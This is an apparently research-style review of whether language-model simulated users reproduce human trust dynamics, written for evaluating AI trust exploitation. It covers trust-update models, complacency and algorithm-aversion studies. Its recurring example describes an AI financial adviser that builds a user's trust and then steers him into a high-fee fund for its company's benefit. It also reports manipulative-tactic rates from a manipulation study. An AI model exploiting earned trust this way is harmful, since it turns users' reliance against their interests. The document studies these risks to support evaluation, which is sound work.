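# Do language-model simulated users reproduce how human trust in AI changes over repeated use?

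## Trust, reliance and simulated users

People who take advice from an automated system learn from experience how far to rely on it. Researchers have measured this learning since the early 1990s, in studies using simulated factories, driving automation and memory tests. It now matters for AI safety too, because an AI system that talks to the same person for months could earn their trust and then misuse it. To test for such behaviour, evaluators often use a language model instructed to play a person. If the simulated user does not gain and lose trust roughly as people do, evaluators may badly misjudge the danger.

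Suppose a man consults an AI adviser about his savings once a week. For eight weeks the advice is mostly good, and he clears a credit-card debt and moves his spare cash to an account with better interest. In the ninth week the adviser recommends a fund with high charges, which benefits the company behind the adviser but not him. Whether he loses money on this same recommendation depends on what he learned from the earlier weeks. If he learned that looking up the charges is a waste of time, he buys the fund. If he caught a mistake in week three and has checked everything since, he finds the charges and leaves his money where it is.

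An adviser's text alone does not show how much harm it does, so a test that measures outcomes needs a user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, separates the harm in a manipulative attempt from the harm in its outcome. In its public-policy experiments, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for a model given only a covert goal. Yet across the study, the two versions often did not differ significantly in how much they influenced people.

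### What the terms mean

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a system when a mistake would have bad consequences. Researchers usually measure it with a rating. *Reliance* is what the person does, such as following the system's advice, delegating a task to it or not checking its work. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, a man may give an AI financial adviser a middling rating but still follow its advice because he is too tired to read a prospectus.

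*Trust dynamics* are the changes in trust and reliance from one interaction to the next, as opposed to their level at one moment. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured the trust half of this directly. Their 75 participants worked through 40 picture-recognition trials with an automated aid and marked their trust after every trial, on a line that the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The quantity of interest was the difference between neighbouring marks:

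trust adjustment(*i*) = trust(*i*) − trust(*i* − 1)

Most earlier studies asked participants to rate their trust only once, at the end of the experiment. Researchers cannot tell from a single rating whether a person's trust was still rising or had just fallen sharply.

A *visible error* is a mistake by the adviser that the user notices. Recommending a fund whose charges use up a pension over twenty years would not be a visible error in week ten, because the user would not yet have noticed the loss. *Automation bias* means following automated advice instead of checking it oneself, so that the system's errors go unnoticed. *Trust exploitation* means that an AI system earns a user's reliance and then uses it against the user's interests, as the adviser does in week nine.

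People lose trust in an automated aid after a visible error, and Yang and colleagues found that an aid's failures moved trust more than its successes did. The lost trust returns slowly. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes drivers whose trust in an automated car fell drastically once they saw that it was imperfect, then recovered gradually over later, reliable stretches. People also tend to check an adviser less as it becomes familiar. Simulated users who don't stay suspicious after an error can therefore make the measured harm from bad advice too high, while those who keep checking as much as they did at first can make it too low.

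### How a simulated user works

A *simulated user* is a language model instructed to play a person using an AI system. Usually the model's parameters stay fixed throughout the test, and it generates each reply from the text in its context window (the text it processes at one time). To make the model act like a particular user, evaluators have to put the necessary text in that window.

Evaluators begin with a persona instruction. *MemAudit* (2026) instructs the model to respond as a specific real person would, "not as a helpful, polite ideal user", and not to open every turn with thanks. The persona is a synthetic profile, and the word "real" is there to discourage generic replies. Evaluators then add a goal or situation. *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing medical chatbots, deliberately separates the persona, whose traits persist across conversations, from the scenario, which applies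 to only one. For example, the persona might be a parent in South Africa who is short of time, and the scenario might be that the parent's child, who already has a diagnosed ear infection, now has a stiff neck and a fever.

On each turn, the evaluators' software adds the adviser's latest message to the transcript, sends the persona, goal and transcript to the model simulating the user, and returns the model's output to the adviser as the user's next message. The adviser receives only what a user would have typed. In *PersonaForge* (2026), for instance, the system under test never receives the simulator's persona, memories or task.

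Within one conversation the growing transcript supplies a history, so a mistake in the third message can affect the tenth. Between conversations there is no such automatic supply. The evaluators must decide what to carry over, and the choice is easiest to follow with a little notation. At any point in session *n*, the model in effect draws the user's next message from a probability distribution

P(message | persona, goal, transcript of session *n* so far, *C*)

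where *C* is whatever text the evaluators have carried over from sessions 1 to *n* − 1.

If simulated users carry nothing over between sessions, *C* is empty and the eight good sessions don't appear in the expression. Given the same goal and the same messages from the adviser, the simulated user will behave in session nine as it would have in session one, apart from sampling randomness. The same would be true after eight disastrous sessions. Even a model that reacts to betrayal much as a human would will show no trust dynamics between sessions, because it has no record of the earlier sessions to react to. An adviser with its own memory may mention how well last month's advice turned out, but then the simulated user's only record is the adviser's account of itself. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI assistants, uses this set-up in its one-off sessions, which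 include a description of the day's event but no memory items. That is reasonable for its purpose but would invalidate a test of trust exploitation.

At the other extreme, the simulated user can draw on a stored history of all earlier dialogue, as in *Momento* (2026). *C* then contains the adviser's conduct, so trust can change in response to it, although the model may generate the same friendly compliance whatever the record contains. Storing the history also does not ensure that the model sees all of it. If the software retrieves only the passages that seem relevant to the current topic, a mistake about insurance in session three may never reach the context window when the conversation turns to funds in session nine. Even a complete transcript of the advice leaves out how the advice worked out. Unless someone records whether the savings account paid what the adviser promised, the simulated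 user cannot judge that recommendation by its result.

A summary of earlier sessions is a compromise, and its usefulness for studying trust depends on what it keeps. For its longer projects, *Personalize-then-Store* gives the simulated user a summary of the facts that earlier sessions established. This keeps the story consistent, but facts about the user's affairs ("he has cleared the card debt") are different from impressions of the adviser ("it got the interest rate wrong and I had to correct it"). The simulated user needs such impressions for its trust to change in response to earlier sessions.

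Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, built a simulated user that carries impressions from one session to the next. Their benchmark follows four users, with personalities taken from two television comedies and then anonymised, through 99 sessions that cover four months of work and private life. Each simulated user keeps notes on how the assistant has treated it, such as "it tends to over-explain", so it can respond more sharply to the third repetition of a mistake than to the first. This is about as close as current designs come to a user with a past, but the researchers still largely determine how trust changes. A user's preferences about how the assistant should behave change only at five events written in advance, in which an action by the assistant has some consequence and the user revises one preference. A person who insists on confirming every message after one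 went out too early has lost some trust in the assistant, but if a simulated user does so because the script changed its settings, that is not evidence that the model would have reacted that way unprompted. Li and colleagues also switch off the user's notes in the short sessions they use for scoring. These choices are not defects in a benchmark of the assistant's memory, which is what they set out to build, but running many sessions is not enough to make it a test of trust.

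### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement that language models "show trust dynamics" can mean at least three things:

- A model responds to an adviser's record.
- A model responds to that record as people do.
- A model that is playing a person responds as people do, and keeps doing so over many sessions.

It is easy to test whether a model's trust responds to evidence. An experimenter varies the adviser's record, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the model's ratings or choices change. The model usually answers as itself and is not asked to play a person. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate with the same partners over a series of games while one participant covertly tried to prevent agreement. The models assessed their partners after each game and carried their trust estimates into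 the next. Models with these estimates could identify the saboteur within a few games, so their trust depended on the record. But accurate estimates did not consistently lead to better agreements. Trust and reliance can therefore differ in models too, and a sensible trust rating from a model cannot replace a measurement of what it does next.

Showing that simulated users trust AI as people do requires human data from the same task, and the two must agree on more than the direction of change. Almost any process that uses past performance will lower its trust after an error, so the comparison should also cover how far trust falls and how long it takes to return while the AI performs well. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a tempting shortcut from trust games, in which one player hands money to another in the hope of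 a return. Models reproduced the direction and significance of the main human results in those games, and researchers inferred that models could be used to study human trust more broadly. That inference is risky because, in the largest comparison the paper reviews, covering 156 experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A finding that simulated users lose trust after an error therefore tells us rather little about people.

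A test of trust exploitation that uses simulated users relies on a model's ability to play a person over many sessions. A model that becomes wary when responding as itself may stay obliging when told to play a courteous retired teacher. It may also play the part well for one conversation but drift by the sixth. Testing this ability would require putting people and simulated users through the same series of sessions with the same adviser and comparing them session by session. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in separate customer-service conversations and found the simulators too cooperative. They leave longer interactions to future benchmarks. They rightly treat an AI system's success with a simulator as evidence only that it can handle that simulator's way of sharing information and reacting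 to mistakes. Whether it would do as well with people remains to be shown.

### Why evaluators use simulated users anyway

Studies with human participants are slow and expensive. In the user study in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), participants were expected to need 35 to 40 minutes for four customer-service tasks. At that pace, nine sessions with a financial adviser would take each participant about an hour and a half. If the sessions were a week apart, as in real use, the experiment would last two months.

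Simulated users can also repeat a long study from the same starting point. Li and colleagues tested four memory systems on each of four language models, and each of the sixteen resulting assistants had to build its own four-month history with the same four users. A human participant could not live through those months sixteen times and start fresh each time, because an experience such as being cheated by an adviser would change how they responded afterwards. Evaluators can reset a simulated user by deleting its notes.

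There is also an ethical reason to use simulated users, which matters most in this field. Akbulut and colleagues hold that inducing real harm in human experiments is not defensible, so they designed their financial task to avoid it. Participants divided a hypothetical $1,000 (or its local equivalent) between two invented funds. Only a small bonus, $1 in the American version, was at stake in the investment part, no money was actually invested, and participants were debriefed afterwards. A faithful test of trust exploitation would have to let people come to depend on an adviser over weeks and then turn the adviser against them, with enough at stake for their dependence to matter. Warning them beforehand would spoil the measurement. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) therefore proposes using synthetic personas, or else consenting participants, for controlled tests of interactive manipulation.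 Some human studies are still possible. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which researchers exposed 120 people to manipulative model outputs and tracked trust, compliance and recovery. But the ethical limits are most restrictive when the stakes are high and the relationship is long.

The reasons for keeping people out of such experiments also prevent evaluators from collecting the human data they need to validate simulated users. Akbulut and colleagues caution that tests with simulated users are only as good as the simulation is realistic. When they generated synthetic dialogues in addition to the real ones, both versions of the model used manipulative tactics at a higher rate, which they think is probably because synthetic participants interact differently from real ones. Replacing a person with a simulated user can therefore change what the adviser does, as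 well as how the listener is affected.

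## How people's trust in automated systems changes with experience

In an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Each participant controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run each one automatically or by hand. They completed 60 runs over three days, including ten for practice, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every run. On runs 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Yang and colleagues report in their own paper that trust in this experiment rose slightly while the pumps worked and fell sharply after each fault.

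Two faults are too few to show why trust drops more after some faults than after others. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a picture-recognition experiment with an aid that failed often, up to 12 times in 40 trials.

### Trust from one trial to the next

Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which kept them from remembering the pictures too well. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they saw two pictures, picked the one they remembered, received the aid's recommendation and picked again. The screen then showed whether their final answer was right, and they rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

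Since people answered both before and after the advice, the researchers could separate what a person could do alone from whether the advice was right and how the trial ended. These were the average changes in trust, on the 100-point scale:

| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
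| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the person was right both before and after the advice, good advice raised trust by 1.2 points and bad advice lowered it by 3.7. When the person was wrong both times, good advice raised trust by 1.6 points and bad advice lowered it by 4.2. Bad advice therefore lowered trust roughly three times as much as good advice raised it. Two other combinations were too rare to analyse.

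The outcome also affected trust, but only when the aid was wrong. People who gave up a right answer because of the aid's bad advice lowered their trust rating by 5.0 points, while those who ignored such advice lowered it by 3.7. This suggests that the man with the savings adviser would lose less trust over a bad tip if he hadn't followed it. People also raised their rating more when the aid was right if they had been wrong themselves (1.9 points against 1.2). They seemed to lower it more when the aid was wrong if they had been right, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07).

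The aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on the size of these steps, but a less reliable aid produced more of the large downward ones. As a result, average trust after the last trial was 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 in the three groups, from the least to the most reliable aid. A simulator could match these final ratings without reproducing the steps that led to them.

Trust ratings are also somewhat related to what people do. In earlier work that Yang and colleagues cite, operators used the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and otherwise took manual control. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) describes a deepfake-detection task in which participants' willingness to agree with an AI's advice depended on their trust in it, which changed during the task.

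### A model with unequal weights

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple model of this process. It treats trust as a running tally of good experience, *a*, and bad experience, *b*:

expected trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A success adds *w*_s to *a*, and a failure adds *w*_f to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent a person's attitude toward the system before using it. The model treats the person's trust at any moment as a draw from a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, and the formula above is the mean of that distribution.

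Take a person with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, so that trust is 0.80, and suppose that *w*_s = 1 and *w*_f = 3. (These numbers are invented for the example.) After one failure, *b* becomes 5:

8 / (8 + 5) = 0.62

Trust has fallen by 0.18. A success at the same point would have raised it only to 9/11, or 0.82. Now suppose the system works perfectly after the failure. The first success brings trust to 9/14, or 0.64, and the next ones add a little less each time. Trust is back at 0.80 when the ratio of good to bad experience is back where it started, which takes *n* successes:

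(*a* + *n w*_s) / (*b* + *w*_f) = *a* / *b*, so *n* = (*a* / *b*) × (*w*_f / *w*_s)

Here, it takes 4 × 3 = 12 successes to undo one failure. The large *w*_f causes the sharp drop because each failure adds a lot to *b* at once. It also slows the recovery because that amount stays in *b*, and successes can only dilute it in steps of *w*_s.

Unequal weights are not the whole explanation, though. If both weights were 1, the failure would still lower trust four times as much as a success would raise it, and recovery would still take four successes. Someone whose trust is already at 0.80 has more room to fall than to rise. Guo and Yang give the exact condition for a failure to move trust more than a success, writing *D* for *a* + *b*:

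*a* / *b* > *w*_s(*D* + *w*_f) / [*w*_f(*D* + *w*_s)]

With equal weights, the right-hand side is 1, so failures have the larger effect whenever trust is above one half. If *w*_f is larger than *w*_s, failures can also have the larger effect at lower levels of trust. So a researcher who sees a large drop in trust followed by a small gain can't conclude that the person weights failures more heavily without knowing how much they trusted the system beforehand.

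In the model, a failure also lowers trust less when the person has more experience with the system. If the person has ten times as much experience in the same proportions (*a* = 80 and *b* = 20), the same failure lowers trust only from 0.80 to 0.78, although it still takes 12 successes to make up the loss. Guo and Yang make the same point about their data, where a first failure could cut trust substantially and a later one might not. An adviser that behaves well for eight weeks may therefore gain both a higher rating and a user whose rating hardly changes when something goes wrong.

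If the system's reliability stays at *r*, trust eventually settles at

*r w*_s / [*r w*_s + (1 − *r*) *w*_f]

This equals *r* when the weights are equal. With the weights in the example, trust in an aid that is right 90% of the time ends up at 0.75.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each done 100 trials of a surveillance task, steering drones with a joystick while a detector flagged possible threats. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical prediction error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model. The fit was good partly because the model received each person's first ten ratings and then a new one every tenth trial. When it received a new rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

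Two of Guo and Yang's assumptions would fail in a test of trust exploitation. They assume that the system's ability stays constant, but the adviser in such a test deliberately changes its behaviour. They also assume that the person learns each result immediately, which rules out slow losses such as high fund charges.

### Types of trajectory

Most of the 39 participants gave trust ratings that closely followed the model's curve. Some gave ratings that fluctuated far more than the detector's record could explain, and four reported almost no trust throughout. Guo and Yang used *k*-means clustering to group people with similar average (log) trust and similar model prediction error. They named the groups Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers, though "Bayesian" here means little more than that the person's ratings followed the model.

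Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three groups among 130 people who worked with a less accurate detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time. Participants could follow its alert without checking or switch screens to look for the threat themselves, but switching screens took time away from steering.

| Type | People | *w*_s | *w*_f | Followed blindly | Cross-checked |
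|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 42% | 51% |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 18% | 78% |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 40% | 54% |

In the largest group, successes had a higher average weight than failures. The averages over all 130 people were 1.64 for a success and 2.57 for a failure, which looks like the textbook result that failures count for more. But the disbelievers, a fifth of the sample, account for nearly half of the total failure weight, so few people in the sample resemble the overall average. Averaging trust curves can mislead in a similar way, because if thirty people's trust rises and falls at different times, their average will be a fairly smooth line.

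The largest group still lost more trust from a failure than it gained from a success, at least at first. Its average starting values (*a* = 232, *b* = 128) give a trust level of 0.64. One failure then lowers trust by 0.0033 and one success raises it by 0.0022, even though successes carry more weight. A few people with very large starting values can dominate these averages, but taken at face value, they suggest that most people's trust in this task barely changed after any single trial.

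I would not lean too hard on the three types themselves.

The size of the prediction error was one of the two measures that defined the clusters, so an "oscillator" is by definition someone the model predicts badly. A participant who moved the slider carelessly would be in the same group. Other researchers, using other measures, have found two types. Chung and Yang cite a division into "confident" and "skeptical" participants in an automated-driving task. The confident participants started with more trust, lost it more slowly and regained more of it.

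A persona's traits are weak grounds for deciding how a simulated user's trust should change. Chung and Yang used a decision tree to predict people's trust trajectory types from seven traits, including extraversion, neuroticism and how much they expected the technology to help them. The tree was right 70% of the time. Labeling everyone a "Bayesian decision maker" would also be right for 70% of the whole sample, but it would miss every disbeliever and oscillator, some of whom the tree identified. A test can still include some simulated users who never come to trust the adviser, and report their results separately.

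### Recovery and repair

How long a loss of trust lasts varies a good deal between experiments. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confident errors by an AI system lowered people's trust, and that the loss persisted over many later interactions. When the system's confidence was misleading for one type of question, people trusted it less on that type in particular. A single trust score, like the one in the Beta model, can't represent a user who believes the adviser about savings accounts but doubts it about insurance.

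*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) links the loss to being let down. Trust generally rose as people watched the AI predict accurately, but it fell on the next tasks after they had relied on the AI and done worse than they would have done alone. Their own performance then suffered, because they made less use of a system that was better than they were on average. (Dietvorst and colleagues' work on algorithm aversion concerns a related choice, between an algorithm and a human, and its generality is in dispute.)

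By contrast, *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) found that people's trust in a bathing robot dropped when it first made errors, then rose almost to its starting level while the robot kept making them. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that these errors may have seemed less serious than those of a feeding robot in the same study. People may also have learned that the mistakes were harmless, which would fit with how Yang and colleagues' participants partly forgave bad advice that did them no harm.

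A system can also try to regain trust through what it tells people. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compared two groups of 19 people who played a game with a robot that broke their trust partway through. By the last rating, average trust had recovered to 7.89, close to its level before the break, in the group that received an explanation, but only to 6.21 in the group that did not. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) reports that promises to do better, apologies and extra information can all work if the timing is right. It also reports that there is too little research on trust repair, and that most of the strategies tested come from studies of trust between people.

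Chung and Yang's list of repair strategies also includes denial. A system that apologizes admits the error and asks the person to hold it against the system less, while a system that denies the error disputes that it happened. In the Beta model, a successful apology would shrink *w*_f for that failure, and a successful denial would keep the failure from being counted. The model doesn't account for either strategy because its only input is the record of successes and failures. This hardly matters for a pump, which can't discuss its errors. But a conversational adviser can explain away every mistake the user catches, so human trust recovery curves measured with silent machines may be a poor guide to how quickly such an adviser regains trust.

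### Complacency and familiarity

Research on complacency deals with people who stop checking the system, whereas in the cases so far the person always found out when it was wrong. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring an automated system less than one should, so that performance suffers. It affects both experts and novices, and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. People who trust a system more also tend to monitor it less effectively. In one study the paper cites, people caught fewer errors with an automated system than when working by hand, even though the system was unreliable.

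Automation bias overlaps with complacency. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition that includes both following a wrong recommendation (a commission error) and failing to notice a problem because the system didn't flag it (an omission error). Buying the costly fund would be a commission error. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Parasuraman and Manzey's review traced both complacency and automation bias to a lack of monitoring in which attention plays the central part.

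If attention is central, the person's circumstances matter as much as their opinion of the system. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people using imperfect decision-support systems are least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. A simulated user doesn't have other tasks or a shift to finish unless the evaluators write them into the scenario, so it has no obvious reason to check less in week nine than in week one, even if its trust ratings rise as a person's would.

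Checking less can also raise trust, which can in turn lead people to check even less. Suppose a person checks only some of the advice and counts every error they miss as a success. This extends Guo and Yang's model, using the same invented weights as before. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, a person who checks everything settles at a trust of 0.57. A person who checks a quarter of the advice notices errors only 5% of the time and settles at 0.86. If that higher trust leads them to check still less, they will notice even fewer errors. Someone who keeps checking has a chance to escape this loop, which may be why the evidence on familiarity looks so mixed.

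Some evidence suggests that people supervise AI systems less as they get used to them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, its programming assistant, which can edit files and run commands. New users let the assistant run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* states that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many click through by reflex. However, most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, and the company was using the figure to argue for a product change.

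Experienced users in the same usage study also seem to supervise more actively. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, reports that people with around ten sessions interrupt the assistant while it works in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users may have stopped approving every step and started stepping in when something looks wrong. These rates don't show whether they catch more errors that way. The default settings require manual approval, so part of the change may just be people configuring the product to their liking. The product also improved over the period, and people who had bad experiences early on may have left before becoming experienced users.

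Surveys show a similar split. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, felt closer to it and volunteered more about themselves, whichever version they used. Participants in the three-wave study *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) also came to see AI as more reliable, but their attitudes towards its reliability, data safety and ethics grew more distinct. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts' trust in an AI developed over time, although they recognised that it was imperfect.

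None of these longitudinal studies shows whether familiarity raises or lowers overreliance. To measure that, researchers would need to know which advice was wrong and whether people followed it, both early on and months later. Higher trust is not overreliance if the system deserves it, and checking less may be sensible if checks rarely find errors. *Open Questions* raises the more worrying possibility that AI support can improve people's results while making them worse at judging their own accuracy. A person who loses that ability over months of use will notice fewer of the adviser's errors, even if they are willing to doubt its advice.

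### From laboratory sessions to months of use

The best measurements of how trust changes come from very short experiments. Yang and colleagues' in-person participants finished their 40 trials in about nine minutes, and Chung and Yang's 100 trials lasted ten seconds each. Participants learned the result every time, had a few dollars in bonuses at stake and had to think about their trust after every trial, which people at home do not do. These experiments are good evidence about how a person reacts to an error they have just seen, but much weaker evidence about whether someone still remembers the error a month later or has lost the habit of checking.

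Fewer studies have observed ordinary use. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) finds little evidence of how people's trust behaviour works with conversational AI in everyday settings. It also questions whether the older view, in which a person evaluates a machine and then decides how far to trust it, fits a system whose performance depends partly on how the person prompts it. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people for four weeks, which earlier research had suggested as the minimum for detecting nonlinear changes. It found that participants' relationships with a generic study chatbot developed differently from their relationships with the AI companions they already used. Even a month-long study may therefore miss some of how these relationships develop if participants have no relationship with the system outside the study.

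In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) tried an easier way to study a longer period. They wrote four logs of an AI agent helping someone over a simulated week, and asked 30 people to read them as if they were that user. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at Days 2, 4 and 7, each time with the log up to that point in view. In one log, the user is taking a language class and tells the agent always to ask before adding a review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on Day 2 but books a session without asking on Day 4.

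The agent's work was correct in all four logs. The only thing that varied was whether it respected the user's wishes about when to ask and when to go ahead. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the agent went from respecting those wishes to ignoring them, and rose by 1.27 when it respected them again. When the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, average trust began at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, even though participants rated the final action as highly appropriate (4.71). One participant explained that "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

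The asymmetry that Lee and Moray saw with faulty pumps also appears when the agent makes no factual error but oversteps. This is useful for tests of trust exploitation, where the adviser's offence is more like a breach of faith than a miscalculation. But the study measured how people think a week of such behaviour should affect trust. Participants got through these logs and ten other scenarios in 40 to 60 minutes, so they had no time to forget Day 2 or get tired of checking, and the agent wasn't filling their own calendars. The sample survey page for Day 4 even reminds participants of their Day 2 rating, which makes it easy to lower the rating deliberately. Participants also never had to decide whether to rely on the agent, so their ratings can't show what they would have done next.

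A simulated user with a stored transcript is in much the same position as these participants, since it also has a written record of a week it did not experience. Oh and colleagues' data are therefore a natural first comparison for simulators. However, a simulator that closely matches people who read the log could still differ from people who used the agent for a week.

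## Algorithm aversion: the Dietvorst experiment given to language models

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet money on forecasts made either by an algorithm or by a human. People often gave up on the algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even though it was the better forecaster. Researchers at the University of Toronto later adapted this experiment for language models, which answered as themselves. The models favoured humans or algorithms depending on how the researchers asked, and newer models gave different answers from older ones.

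### The human experiment

In the first of five studies, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They received eight pieces of information about each applicant, such as test scores and essay quality, and forecast how well the applicant had gone on to do, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model that the researchers had built from the same kind of information also made forecasts.

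Three of the four groups first went through 15 applicants without pay and learned the true result after each one. One group made its own forecasts, another saw only the model's, and a third did both. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then moved on to ten paid forecasts, each worth $1 if it came within five percentiles of the true result. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

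People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it, but seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves. The model was still the better bet for every group, and would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

Confidence, which participants rated from 1 to 5, showed a similar pattern:

| Group | Forecasts seen before the bet | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
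|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Human | Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Model | The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Model and human | Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People who had seen the model's forecasts were about equally confident in the model and in themselves. Across the studies, most of them still bet on the human. But they rated their confidence after betting, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice.

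In two of the other studies, people ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another, they chose between the model's forecasts and someone else's instead of their own. The effect appeared in all four studies that varied what people saw, but its size differed. The test statistics comparing people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model correspond to a correlation of 0.38 in the first study and 0.15 in the larger airline study.

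Of the people who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better than the human. As a group, they were still less likely to bet on the model than people who hadn't seen its forecasts, although this difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study. Dietvorst and colleagues also report results for people in the larger airline study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

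Disappointment may explain part of the effect. People in that study's control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had watched only the model expected 15. It got six. People also overestimated themselves. The control group expected to rank 17 states exactly right, and those who had tried the task expected eight, but the real figure was about two. Expectations of each forecaster were therefore about half as high among people who had seen it at work, but only the model lost a significant share of its bets.

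Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people learn more from a machine's mistakes than from a human's. Participants also thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. A person who expects a machine to keep repeating its error has a stronger reason to stop using it after one mistake.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of a single visible error. Participants who saw the model's forecasts saw both successes and failures, and no group saw a perfect record. The unequal weights for success and failure described in the previous section could explain the aversion, but participants may also have simply corrected unrealistic expectations. They chose only once, so the experiment doesn't show how long their aversion would have lasted.

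### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithms when they have not seen them make mistakes. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and estimated again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but the researchers told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. They measured how far people moved toward it:

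weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes the guess to 156 has moved 6 of the 13 pounds toward the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 0.46. On average, people gave a weight of 0.45 to advice labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 to advice labelled as other people's. They also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice when predicting the popularity of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and the researchers predicted, on average, that people would follow the human advice more.

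Logg and colleagues also reran the control condition from one of the airline studies, in which people bet without seeing any forecasts. When the choice was between the algorithm and themselves, 66% chose the algorithm. When the alternative was another participant, 88% did. This is consistent with Dietvorst and colleagues' results, since their control groups either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite *Algorithm Aversion* as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, when its finding is about what happens after people see an algorithm err.

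Seeing an algorithm err does not always cause aversion. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an expert system's output after it erred. In Logg and colleagues' last experiment, national-security professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or other people, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who received the algorithm's advice.

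Attitudes may also be changing. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) cites recent work on the public's growing trust in algorithms, including Chacon's 2025 article *The end of algorithm aversion*. People who trust AI more in general may not be more forgiving of a mistake they have just seen. But evaluators who compare a simulated user with participants from a decade ago may be using a pattern that has since weakened.

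### Ratings and bets from eight models in 2024

Bo and colleagues tested eight models in mid-2024, all of which newer versions have since replaced. In their first study, each model rated its trust in a human expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. The models gave both ratings in the same response, on a scale from 1 to 100, without any information about past performance. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each model. All eight models gave the human a higher average rating, by the following number of points:

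| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (3.5 Turbo and 4 Turbo) | 8.61 | 10.90 |
| Llama 3 | 30.68 | 26.74 |
| Llama 3.1 | 27.97 | 19.95 |
| Claude 3 (Haiku and Sonnet) | 17.41 | 5.14 |

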